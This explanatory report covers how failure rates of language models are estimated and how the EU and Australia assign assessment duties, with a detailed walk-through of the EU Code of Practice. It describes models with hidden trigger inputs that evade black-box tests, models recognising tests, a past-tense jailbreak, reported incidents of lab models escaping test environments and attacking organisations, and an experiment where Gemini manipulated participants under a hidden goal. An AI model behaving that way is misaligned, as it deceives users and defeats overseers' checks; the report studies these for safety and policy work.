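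They tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the most effective prompt were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that accurate can be enough for a developer to judge whether to expect no failures or thousands.

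The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest. Jones and colleagues never forecast further than three orders of magnitude, and they drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. The method therefore helps when the number of tests is limited, but the tests must still resemble real use.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a newer method for estimating how often a model produces one known failure in response to one prompt. The method starts with two versions of a model, from before and after fine-tuning against the failure. It compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each next token, then reverses the change made by fine-tuning and continues past the earlier version until the failure is common. It counts the failures in about 1,000 outputs at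 that point, works out how fast the rate falls on the way back, and extends that trend to the real models.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. The worst estimate was about eight times too low. The evidence comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code. The method requires the token probabilities of both versions, which an outside assessor of a closed model will rarely have.

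Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original, unaltered model and devote more computation to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in a failure. All three methods need the assessor to specify the failure beforehand, so none can estimate the rate of a harm that nobody has thought of.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

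More tests do not help if they measure the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a system's results in tests before release and its performance in real use. One cause is contamination, which occurs when a developer trains a model on questions that evaluators later use to test it. The model can then repeat memorised answers, and most developers do not track or disclose contamination. Another cause is the multiple-choice format, in which a model can often find the right option by a shortcut.

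A benchmark can also miss a change that matters a great deal to users. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

The definition of a failure also affects the result. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS answered with gibberish 6.1 per cent of the time. Gemma produced almost no gibberish but failed to refuse in 14.1 per cent of cases. Gibberish may be harmless in a chat about a poison but serious in a tool that relays emergency instructions, so whether it counts as a safety failure depends on the product.

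### People and languages that tests leave out

A benchmark's threat model is the set of harms, attacks and settings that its designers chose to cover. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population that a threat model covers and the population that uses the system. For example, a benchmark in English may reveal little about an assistant's risks to users in Lagos who write in Yoruba or users in Dhaka who write in Bengali.

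To see whether the safety gap between English and other languages still exists, Gaikwad gave 75 harmful requests from HarmBench to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second model labelled none of the 75 English answers unsafe, but 35 of the 375 answers in the other languages (9.3 per cent). Applying the rule of three to the English results gives a failure rate below about 4 per cent, which would have been badly misleading as a figure for all six languages.

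The experiment provides weaker evidence than its total of 450 answers suggests. Of these, 375 come from the same 75 requests translated into five languages, so they are not independent, but the reported significance test assumes they are. No native speaker checked the labels, and some answers may have been labelled unsafe because of translation or classification errors. Still, there were at least five unsafe answers in each of the five languages, so the whole difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

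Gaikwad also tested 25 requests for copyrighted text but left them out of the results. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so a high safety score for Yoruba would have reflected its poor command of the language. Bengio and colleagues report similar unevenness in knowledge from another study, in which models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday American culture and 12 per cent of those about Ethiopian culture.

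Medicine has had the same problem with pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a finger. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More readings from people with light skin would not have revealed this difference.

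Developers can add tests for harms they missed once users report them. Gaikwad accepts that this works to some extent but points out that databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. Developers are therefore less likely to hear about a harm to Yoruba speakers than one to English speakers.

### What black-box testing cannot rule out

Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so evaluators could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

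*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, February 2026) analyses mathematically how far differences between tests and real use could mislead an evaluator. It considers black-box testing, in which the evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. In its example, a safe model and an unsafe one behave identically except on certain trigger inputs, to which the unsafe model gives harmful answers. These triggers are rare in the tests but common in real use.

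Suppose the triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs and 20 per cent of real inputs, and always cause harm. In 1,000 random tests, the chance of meeting no trigger at all is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. The two models then produce the same results, and no analysis of those results can tell them apart, though one never causes harm and the other does so in a fifth of its uses. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, any method of estimating the harm rate will be wrong by an average of at least

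(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where ε is the share of triggers in the tests, δ their share in real use, L the extra harm that a trigger causes and m the number of tests. In the example this comes to 4.5 percentage points.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not solve the problem if the triggers follow no pattern the evaluator could discover. A further theorem covers triggers that work like a cryptographic lock. An evaluator without the key or any way to run the lock could not find these triggers with any feasible amount of testing. The theorem rests on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

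The theorems concern models constructed to be as hard to test as possible, and Srivastava does not claim that ordinary trained models behave like this. In practice, an assessor can often guess the triggers. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose tests contained little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. The remedy in that case is to test in snow. The theorems matter most for the claim that tests alone have proved a model safe, because that claim assumes the model has no hidden triggers. Evidence for this assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's training, its internal workings or monitoring after release.

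### What tests do well

One verified case is enough to prove that a failure exists, even if the assessor does not know how common the failure is or whether the prompt was typical. Palia and colleagues give the example of a model that provides usable help with building a chemical weapon, where a single instance may justify restricting access. To find such cases, the red team should search as hard as it can, even though its success rate will then not show how common the failure is.

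Tests can also compare two versions of a model if both receive the same prompts under the same conditions. The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is only 23 per cent. By the same formula, about 340 prompts for each version are enough to detect a fall from 10 per cent to 5 per cent.

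Checking a fix is often easier still, because the evaluator already has an input that causes the failure. If a prompt produced a harmful answer in 30 of 100 attempts before the fix and in none of 100 afterwards, the fix has clearly worked for that prompt, and the rule of three puts the remaining rate below 3 per cent. The evaluator should then try other wordings, since Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Fixes for rare failures take far more work to check. In one of the coding tasks that Reichherzer and colleagues used, 2,000 outputs from each version typically contained no failure at all, so direct counting needed a few hundred thousand outputs to show whether the fine-tuning had helped.

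## Choosing whether to assess the model, the product or the use

An assessor who can run 3,000 tests has to decide what to run them on. For the bank's loan summariser, the assessor can test the LLM by itself, before anyone has built anything with it, or test the summariser with its instructions, document access and filters. The assessor can also study the use, by looking at how loan officers read the summaries and what then happens to applicants. This decision comes first because it largely determines who does the work and what counts as a failure. Lawmakers make the same choice when they decide whom to put duties on.

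Most of the arguments below date from 2022 to 2024, when the EU was negotiating its AI Act and Australia was consulting on its own rules.

### The case for assessing the use

In October 2023, Google, which develops models and builds products with them, argued to the EU's negotiators that the safety of a general-purpose model, and its effect on people's rights, depend on the application (*Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, 2023). Google therefore proposed that the law cover such a model only when someone deploys it in a high-risk use. For developers of the most advanced models, it proposed a separate code of practice, which the European Commission would draw up with industry and AI experts.

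Google also opposed sorting models by size or popularity. A model with few users can do great damage if those users make decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people may use another model for trivial tasks. Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to car crash tests. But crash tests use an agreed speed and barrier, and Google conceded that nobody had yet established comparable tests for models. It also wrote that risk comes from harmful capabilities and not from scale alone. This is hard to reconcile with assessing only uses, because a model has its capabilities however people use it.

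The legal scholar Martin Ebers reaches a similar position from the theory of regulation. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a risk-based law should regulate applications and leave the technology alone. The AI Act itself uses the usual definition of risk, by probability and severity. For general-purpose models, however, it uses the term systemic risk, which refers to large-scale effects on the EU market or on society. Ebers objects that nobody can quantify such effects in the same way, and that the Act gives developers no guidance on which risks count. (The research had support from CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, which Ebers discloses in the first footnote.)

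Ebers is almost as critical of the Act's rules on uses. The Act lists high-risk uses in advance, so a tool that only finds duplicates in a dataset can count as high-risk because of the sector it serves, and its maker has to show that it is harmless. But the high-risk rules may not apply at all to a health app that falls just short of being a medical device. Anyone assessing the use therefore has to examine the actual case, because the sector alone indicates little about the risk.

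Wang and colleagues explain why rules for models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A story generator and a loan summariser built on one model share almost nothing except technical properties, such as the model's size, which are little help in assessing the harm either product might cause. Rules that target a technique also encourage people to evade them by switching to another. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law was meant to control.

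Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators look at what AI does and what follows from it. They would let technical properties of a model trigger a rule only if three conditions hold:

1. Rules about activities and consequences are impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology or its configuration.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it may do.

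The loan summariser does not meet the first condition, because discrimination law can already apply to the bank. Sexual images of real people made without their consent are a better candidate. An image generator can produce them cheaply and in large numbers, and they are hard to remove afterwards, so Wang and colleagues suggest that a law could require a filter in the generator. Help with biological weapons plausibly meets the first two conditions, but whether it meets the third depends on how much useful research the safeguards would obstruct.

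Their last recommendation is to study the whole risk chain, meaning the steps from intention to harm. For a biological weapon, someone has to turn an idea into data, such as a pathogen's genome, then make a live organism, culture it, test it and release it. An LLM may shorten the early steps, but the later ones still need materials and a laboratory. Regulators should find out which of these barriers the existing controls rely on, and whether AI weakens them by merging steps, finding uncontrolled materials or saving time and money. Testing the model's answers covers one part of this chain, so an assessor who wants to estimate the probability of an attack also needs evidence about the other parts.

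### The case for assessing the model

A flaw in a general-purpose model can reach every product built on it. *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) cites a market survey that counted more than 800 applications of such models in July 2023, up from 300 in January. The businesses behind these applications inherit the model's flaws and often cannot manage them. Testing each product separately would also be wasteful. If 800 builders each ran 3,000 tests for the same inherited flaw, they would run 2.4 million tests in total, while the developer could test for it with 3,000. The saving is smaller in practice, because fine-tuning and tools can change a model's behaviour, so each builder still has to check its own version.

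*Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) argues that some harms will occur however builders adapt the model, and that only changes to the model itself can address them. Its examples include hate speech and the reproduction of phone numbers and medical documents that the model memorised in training. It had more than 50 signatories, according to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation whose staff helped to lead the brief.

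Gebru and colleagues wrote partly in response to a draft by the Council, which represents the EU's member governments. The draft would have freed developers from their duties if their instructions excluded all high-risk uses and they had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues compared this kind of disclaimer to privacy notices, which few people learn anything from. The disclaimer would have passed liability to smaller companies with less access to the model, while the developer kept control of the data and the design.

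The severity of possible harms is another reason to assess a model before it has a specific use. In its 2023 submission to the Australian consultation, the Gradient Institute, a nonprofit research body, pointed out that developers do not design a model's capabilities one by one. As they increase the computing power used in training, the model may learn to do modular arithmetic or converse in Farsi, but it may also acquire dangerous abilities that nobody notices before release. If one of these could help someone cause a pandemic, it would be too late to discover it when the model was first used that way.

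The Gradient Institute wanted developers of the most capable models to show before release that their models pose no danger to public safety, as drug makers must show that a drug is safe. No developer could meet this standard if it were taken literally, because a limited number of tests cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Drug makers also have an easier task, since they test a drug for a stated condition in a stated group of patients. A workable rule would have to name the dangerous abilities and specify how much evidence is enough.

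### The case for dividing the work

Mozilla's brief *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) describes a case in which neither the model's developer nor the company building a product on it could do the whole assessment. A company wants an LLM to summarise job applicants' writing samples. It rents the model from a developer and fine-tunes it on samples and summaries from earlier applicants. EU law treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so someone has to document the training data, test the product's accuracy and arrange human oversight.

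The hiring company has never seen the original training data, so it cannot document it, and the developer may regard the data as a trade secret. The developer cannot test the summaries properly because it does not know how recruiters will use them and has no access to the samples used for fine-tuning. Mozilla proposes that the developer should meet every requirement it can and pass on the information needed for the rest. The hiring company should then test the product in conditions close to real recruitment and make sure people supervise it.

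Mozilla wanted an exception for models published openly and not as a commercial service, provided that builders can get the information they need to comply. It feared that without one, volunteers and researchers would stop publishing models, and more research would move into large companies, where outsiders cannot examine it.

*Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), by the think tank The Future Society, also proposes dividing duties by the kind of model, using three tiers. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who then numbered about 10, would have all the duties. The roughly 14 developers of other general-purpose models, six of them also in the top tier, would have fewer duties for those models, and the more than 400 providers of generative AI products would have fewer still. The tiers depend on how general a model's capabilities are, which The Future Society considers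 a good predictor of risk.

The Gradient Institute also wanted to divide the work, but by the source of the risk. It wanted existing law, such as medical standards, privacy law and discrimination law, to cover risks that come from a particular application. Risks that arise in developing the most capable models would need new rules specific to the technology.

It rejected the tiers in the Australian discussion paper, partly because a product can have a high risk of one harm and a low risk of another. The loan summariser might discriminate against applicants without spreading misinformation. A single "high" rating could require its builder to pay for controls against misinformation and still leave the discrimination unaddressed. This objection applies less to The Future Society's tiers if lawmakers use them only to decide how thorough an assessment should be, and then choose controls based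 on its findings.

### The points in dispute

The disagreement is partly about access to information. Those who favour assessing the model argue that builders cannot see its training data or weights. One reply is that developers can supply documents, but Google wanted to limit what these contain. It was willing to disclose its red-teaming methods but opposed a duty to share the results, arguing that this could expose trade secrets and help attackers. Both concerns are reasonable, but a builder that knows only the methods cannot calculate even a rough upper bound on the failure rate. A confidential report to the builder or the regulator would address much of Google's concern.

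The opposite objection is that developers do not know how people use their models. A developer that runs the model on its own computers may be able to see the loan files that go in and the summaries that come out, but it cannot see whether the loan officer checks a summary against the file or what happens to the applicant.

A second dispute is over who can fix a fault. If a model reveals a private phone number that it memorised, Gebru and colleagues would have the developer fix the model. A builder might instead filter phone numbers out of the answers, which helps, but the filter may miss a number written out in words, the number stays in the weights, and every other builder needs a filter too. If the fault is that loan officers approve summaries without reading the files, the developer can do little, but the bank can change its procedure this week.

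The hardest question is whether anyone can foresee a harm without knowing the use. Wang and colleagues doubt this is possible for most harms, and the dietary advice that is safe for most adults but dangerous for someone on insulin supports their view. Gebru and colleagues reply that a developer can look for general sources of risk without imagining every use. Each view is right about some hazards. To tell which view applies, an assessor can try to describe the failure without mentioning the user, the product or the decision. "The model gives working instructions for a nerve agent" passes this check, but "the summary leaves out something that matters" fails because what matters depends on the loan.

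Applied to hazards that have already come up, the check gives roughly this division:

| Hazard | Where to assess it first | What remains for others |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a nerve agent | The model | The builder checks again after fine-tuning or adding tools |
| Disclosure of memorised personal data | The model | The builder tests for leaks from its own data sources |
| Missing medical advice in a voice assistant | The product, by voice | The developer tests the underlying speech model |
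| Omission of foreign qualifications from loan summaries | The product, on realistic loan files | The bank studies its refusals, and the developer looks for causes in the training data |
| Loan officers who trust summaries too much | The use | The builder makes the original file easy to consult |

An assessor may have to depart from this division. For example, if a small builder gets no useful answer from the developer, it has to either test for everything that could harm its own customers or choose another model.

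### What the EU chose

EU lawmakers adopted rules for both models and uses. In simplified form, the main duties are these:

| What the rules cover | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation, inform builders, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Since August 2025 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | All of the above, and also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack | Since August 2025 |
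| AI systems in high-risk uses | Manage risks, check data quality, keep records, and ensure human oversight and accuracy | From December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring; from August 2028 for AI in products under existing safety law, such as toys |

Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Openly published models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, which is close to what Mozilla had asked for.

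This arrangement resembles Mozilla's division of work, but its parts take effect at different times. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but lawmakers postponed them. For more than a year, the developer of the LLM in the hiring example therefore has duties under the Act while the high-risk duties for the recruitment product do not yet apply. Data protection and discrimination law still cover the hiring company. Even so, an assessor should not treat the developer's compliance with the Act as evidence that somebody has assessed the use.

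Developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. A company that modifies a model heavily enough can become subject to the same duties.

### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. For an LLM that uses all its weights for every token, a common estimate of the training compute is

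C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Another 2 trillion tokens would take it just above.

 Nothing in this estimate describes what the data contained or which safeguards the developer added.

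Google made this objection before the Act was final, arguing that two models trained with the same amount of compute are unlikely to be equally safe if only one developer checks its data for bias and keeps testing its model. Google also noted that small models can perform surprisingly well and that a developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one. Ebers adds that models below the threshold can be just as risky as those above it, and that the threshold was a political compromise. According to Ebers, France and Germany lobbied to keep two European companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

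The Future Society defended compute as a temporary stand-in for generality. Developers know how much compute they use and can predict it, because compute is a major part of their costs. Maham and Küspert likewise expected capabilities, and therefore risks, to grow with model size, but acknowledged that data and better algorithms also matter. Wang and colleagues accepted that a compute threshold is easy to verify and allows intervention before release, but warned that it can include harmless models and miss harmful ones.

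If the threshold includes a harmless model, its developer pays for an unnecessary assessment, but if it misses a dangerous one, possibly nobody assesses that model for systemic risk. The Act partly remedies both errors. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. Ebers points out that the Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks without a new law. The threshold is therefore defensible as a trigger for closer examination, but it would be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and an assessor should not treat a model just below it as safe.

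### The first enforcement of the model rules

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's annual sales. Its first major inquiries concern models that attacked other organisations during tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

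The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. It wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they affected organisations in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, but a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

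The Act's exemption for research creates the legal difficulty. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

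Whatever the Commission decides, the incidents show a gap in assessment by use. The harm occurred during testing, when there was no customer use to assess. A question-and-answer test of the model alone might also have missed the problem, since the agents needed tools and a network connection to attack anyone. Assessments of such agents have to cover the model together with its tools and test environment, and begin before testing.

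### Australia's changes of course

Australia's consultation on how a risk-based approach might apply to general-purpose models closed on 4 August 2023. In its interim response, the government said it was considering binding requirements for developing and using AI ("mandatory guardrails") and would work with industry on a voluntary safety standard.

In September 2024 the government published a proposal for ten mandatory guardrails, including risk management, testing and human oversight. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a page by an organisation that responded to the proposal, describes a system that would define high-risk AI through a set of principles and place duties on both developers and deployers. Such principles suit known uses, but nobody could foresee every application of general-purpose models, so the government proposed a separate category for them and asked whether the guardrails should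 apply to every such model. This answered the 2023 question more directly than the discussion paper's low, medium and high levels did. The government also acknowledged risks that a list of ordinary uses would miss, such as weaponisation and loss of control.

The Australian government released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard alongside its paper on mandatory guardrails, according to the Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*. Companies could adopt similar practices while the debate about binding rules continued.

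In 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's advisory body on economic policy, recommended looking for gaps in existing law first and keeping rules neutral between technologies. The Gradient Institute (2025) objected that this treated all AI as a conventional technology. This fits its 2023 submission, which supported using existing law to address the risks of particular applications but not to govern the development of the most capable models. A search for gaps in the laws on lending, medicine and employment may reveal very little about a dangerous ability that no one has yet used.

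The government abandoned the mandatory guardrails in December 2025, when it decided in its National AI Plan to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators. This changed little for the loan summariser, because the bank still had to follow credit, privacy and discrimination laws. It affected developers more, because the guardrails would have required them to assess general-purpose models before anyone had chosen a use for them. The government changed its approach in July and August 2026, so the December plan is not a reliable guide to current Australian policy.

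## How a developer assesses a limited set of risks

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has built a product with it. Under the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose models, the developer can do this without listing every use, by selecting a few grave risks and tracing each one from its causes to the harm. Independent experts drafted the procedure for the European Commission, and the full text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The Code is voluntary and its Safety & Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, but the developer of any general-purpose model can use the same method.

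Commitment 2 of the chapter covers finding the risks, Commitment 3 analysing them, and Commitment 4 deciding whether they are acceptable.

### From a long list to a short one

The developer begins with a long list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to the environment. A checklist helps at this stage, and Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled one for general-purpose models in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. Its entries include web data too plentiful to filter for poisoned or toxic material. The researchers warn that the checklist is not exhaustive and advise developers to hire experienced specialists as well.

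The developer then keeps only the systemic risks. A systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The developer also considers whether the harm would be fast or irreversible and whether a few people could cause a lot of it.

Four specified risks go on the short list whatever this filtering produces:

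- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model helps someone to carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or switch off the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model helps with sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

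Harmful manipulation is the example for the remaining steps because researchers have published their tests for it and describing those tests does not help anyone do harm.

### How many scenarios are enough

For each risk on the short list, the developer writes scenarios, which are accounts of how the risk could turn into harm. For manipulation, it might write these:

- A political group builds a chat product with hidden instructions to turn users against a proposal before a referendum.
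- A fraudster uses the model to pose as a colleague and write to a central bank official for weeks, in order to influence a decision.
- The model has learned in training to seek users' approval, and misleads them without anyone telling it to.

The chapter calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios but gives no figure. A workable rule is to stop when another scenario would not change what the developer tests, estimates or controls. Each of the three scenarios above meets this standard, because the referendum requires a study of ordinary people, the official requires a test of tailored deception, and the approval-seeking model requires a test without manipulative instructions. A further scenario in which a company rather than a political group hides the instructions would be unnecessary, because the same study and safeguards would cover it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*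 (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the company analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them.

### Outside information and tests

Before testing, the developer gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as research, incident records, expert interviews and comparisons with models already on the market. This information can change the tests. For example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes earlier experiments in which an AI persuaded people mainly by supplying many facts. Personal tailoring added little in those experiments, although another team found that tailored messages worked considerably better. A developer who searched transcripts only for flattery and threats would miss a one-sided selection of facts.

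The chapter requires testers to have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and to try at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would. Part of the testing must be open-ended, to catch behaviour nobody predicted. The chapter suggests at least 20 working days for most risks. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, but a developer that has searched for qualified ones and found none can proceed without them, allowing for the extra uncertainty.

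Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with the model for at least five rounds, while a control group read information cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. Afterwards the participants rated their belief again and chose whether to act on it, including with money. In one version of the chat, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative techniques. In another, it had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive or invent anything.

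The model could manipulate when instructed to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. Results differed between topics and between countries, so a developer can't assume that a study of British voters also applies to Indian patients. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how often it succeeded. Counting these techniques in transcripts with a program is cheap, but it can't reliably replace measuring success, which takes thousands of people.

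The study has limits as evidence of risk. A chat may persuade people better than cards for reasons unrelated to manipulation, and the measure of success also counts honest persuasion. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is more informative about manipulation. The stakes were also low, because the researchers could not ethically cause serious harm.

Developers don't have to repeat such work for every model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Google tested Gemini 3 Pro, found that it reached none of the company's critical levels, and relied on those results for a less capable model. The Code permits this if the new model scores no higher on tests of general ability and of the specific risk, apart from minor differences, and if the developer foresees no materially different scenario and knows of no other change that would increase the risk.

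### From a scenario to an estimate

In risk modelling, the developer breaks a scenario into steps and asks how likely each one is. The referendum scenario could look like this:

probability per year = a × b

votes changed = N × s

Here a is the chance each year that a capable group attempts a campaign, b the chance that the campaign gets past the developer's monitoring, N the number of people it reaches, and s the share of them who change their vote because of it. With invented values of 20 per cent for a, 25 per cent for b, 2 million for N and 1 per cent for s, there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a campaign that changes 20,000 votes. The developer also has to report the risk without its safeguards. Without monitoring, b is 1 and the probability rises to 20 per cent, so monitoring cuts the probability by three quarters.

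An experiment like the one on Gemini 3 Pro helps estimate only s. The other values come from incident records and expert judgement, and may be far off. If a could be from 5 to 50 per cent and b from 10 to 50 per cent, the probability lies between 0.5 and 25 per cent.

The Code lets the developer express the result as a word such as "moderate", as a cell in a risk matrix, or as numbers. The argument for words is that a figure of 5 per cent looks like a measurement when it is mostly a guess. But one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 0.5 per cent and another 25 per cent, and no later event could show that the estimate was wrong. A numerical range with stated assumptions is usually better than a word or a single figure, because a reader who disagrees with an assumption can put in another value. A developer that prefers words should at least define beforehand the range each word covers.

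### Tiers and the safety margin

The developer then compares the model with risk tiers, levels defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the current model hasn't reached. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks, but the developer may use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance, so they can't relax the standard just before a release.

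Google's tier for manipulation covers models that could be misused to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts (Google DeepMind, 2025). This definition gives no numerical threshold for "substantially". A developer could, for example, set the threshold at 10 percentage points, so that a model reaches the tier if the share of people who commit money to the option the model promotes is at least 10 points higher than in a control group.

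Releasing any model that scores below 10 would be unwise, which is why the Code requires a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that failed to bring out the full ability, for improvements after the assessment and for safeguards that stop working. If better prompting could raise the effect by a fifth, and improvements before the next assessment could raise it by a further 30 per cent, the true effect today must stay below

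10 ÷ (1.2 × 1.3) ≈ 6.4 points

Sampling error further lowers the largest measured effect the developer can accept. With 1,000 people in each group and about a quarter of the control group committing money, the margin of error is nearly 4 percentage points, so the developer could accept a measured effect of only about 2.6 points. With 4,000 people in each group, it could accept about 4.5 points. A developer that pays for a larger study can therefore release a somewhat more persuasive model at the same level of caution.

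Google creates a safety margin by setting alert thresholds low enough to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of the company's own card from February 2026. Under Google's framework, an alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan. If the company concludes that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may include changing the threshold. That is reasonable when new evidence shows that the old threshold was too cautious. But unless Google publishes its reason, outsiders can't tell whether it has such evidence or is reducing its margin because a model reached the threshold.

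### Deciding whether to proceed

Under the Code, a developer may go ahead only if it judges each identified risk and the overall systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

Suppose the study with 1,000 people in each group measured an effect of 5 points. This is below the tier but well above the 2.6 that the margin allows, so the developer can't release the model as it stands. It could train the model to refuse hidden goals of this kind, limit access to customers it has checked, and monitor for coordinated campaigns. It would then repeat the study while testers try to get around these safeguards. Someone also needs the authority to block the release, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for dividing such responsibilities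 within a company.

A developer may argue that its release adds little risk because similar models are already available. Google's framework allows this argument for misuse, on the grounds that the added risk is probably low if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. The reasoning is sound for one release, but if every developer uses it, each can cite the others' models while the total risk grows. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office took a restrictive view of clauses that let a developer advance because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the office said that developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

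### A wider list from Berkeley

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of risks in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Their profile, published by the University of California, Berkeley, adapts a voluntary framework from the American standards institute NIST. They ask developers to identify reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses, and the effects of these on individuals, vulnerable groups and society. A harm can count even if older and weaker models also cause it.

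The profile has its own list of factors that could make harm severe, and much of it matches the Code's specified risks. The list also includes correlated bias, where many products have the same fault because they use the same model. If ten banks use loan summarisers built on the same LLM and one summary omits an applicant's foreign degree, the other nine may well omit it too, in which case going to another bank won't help.

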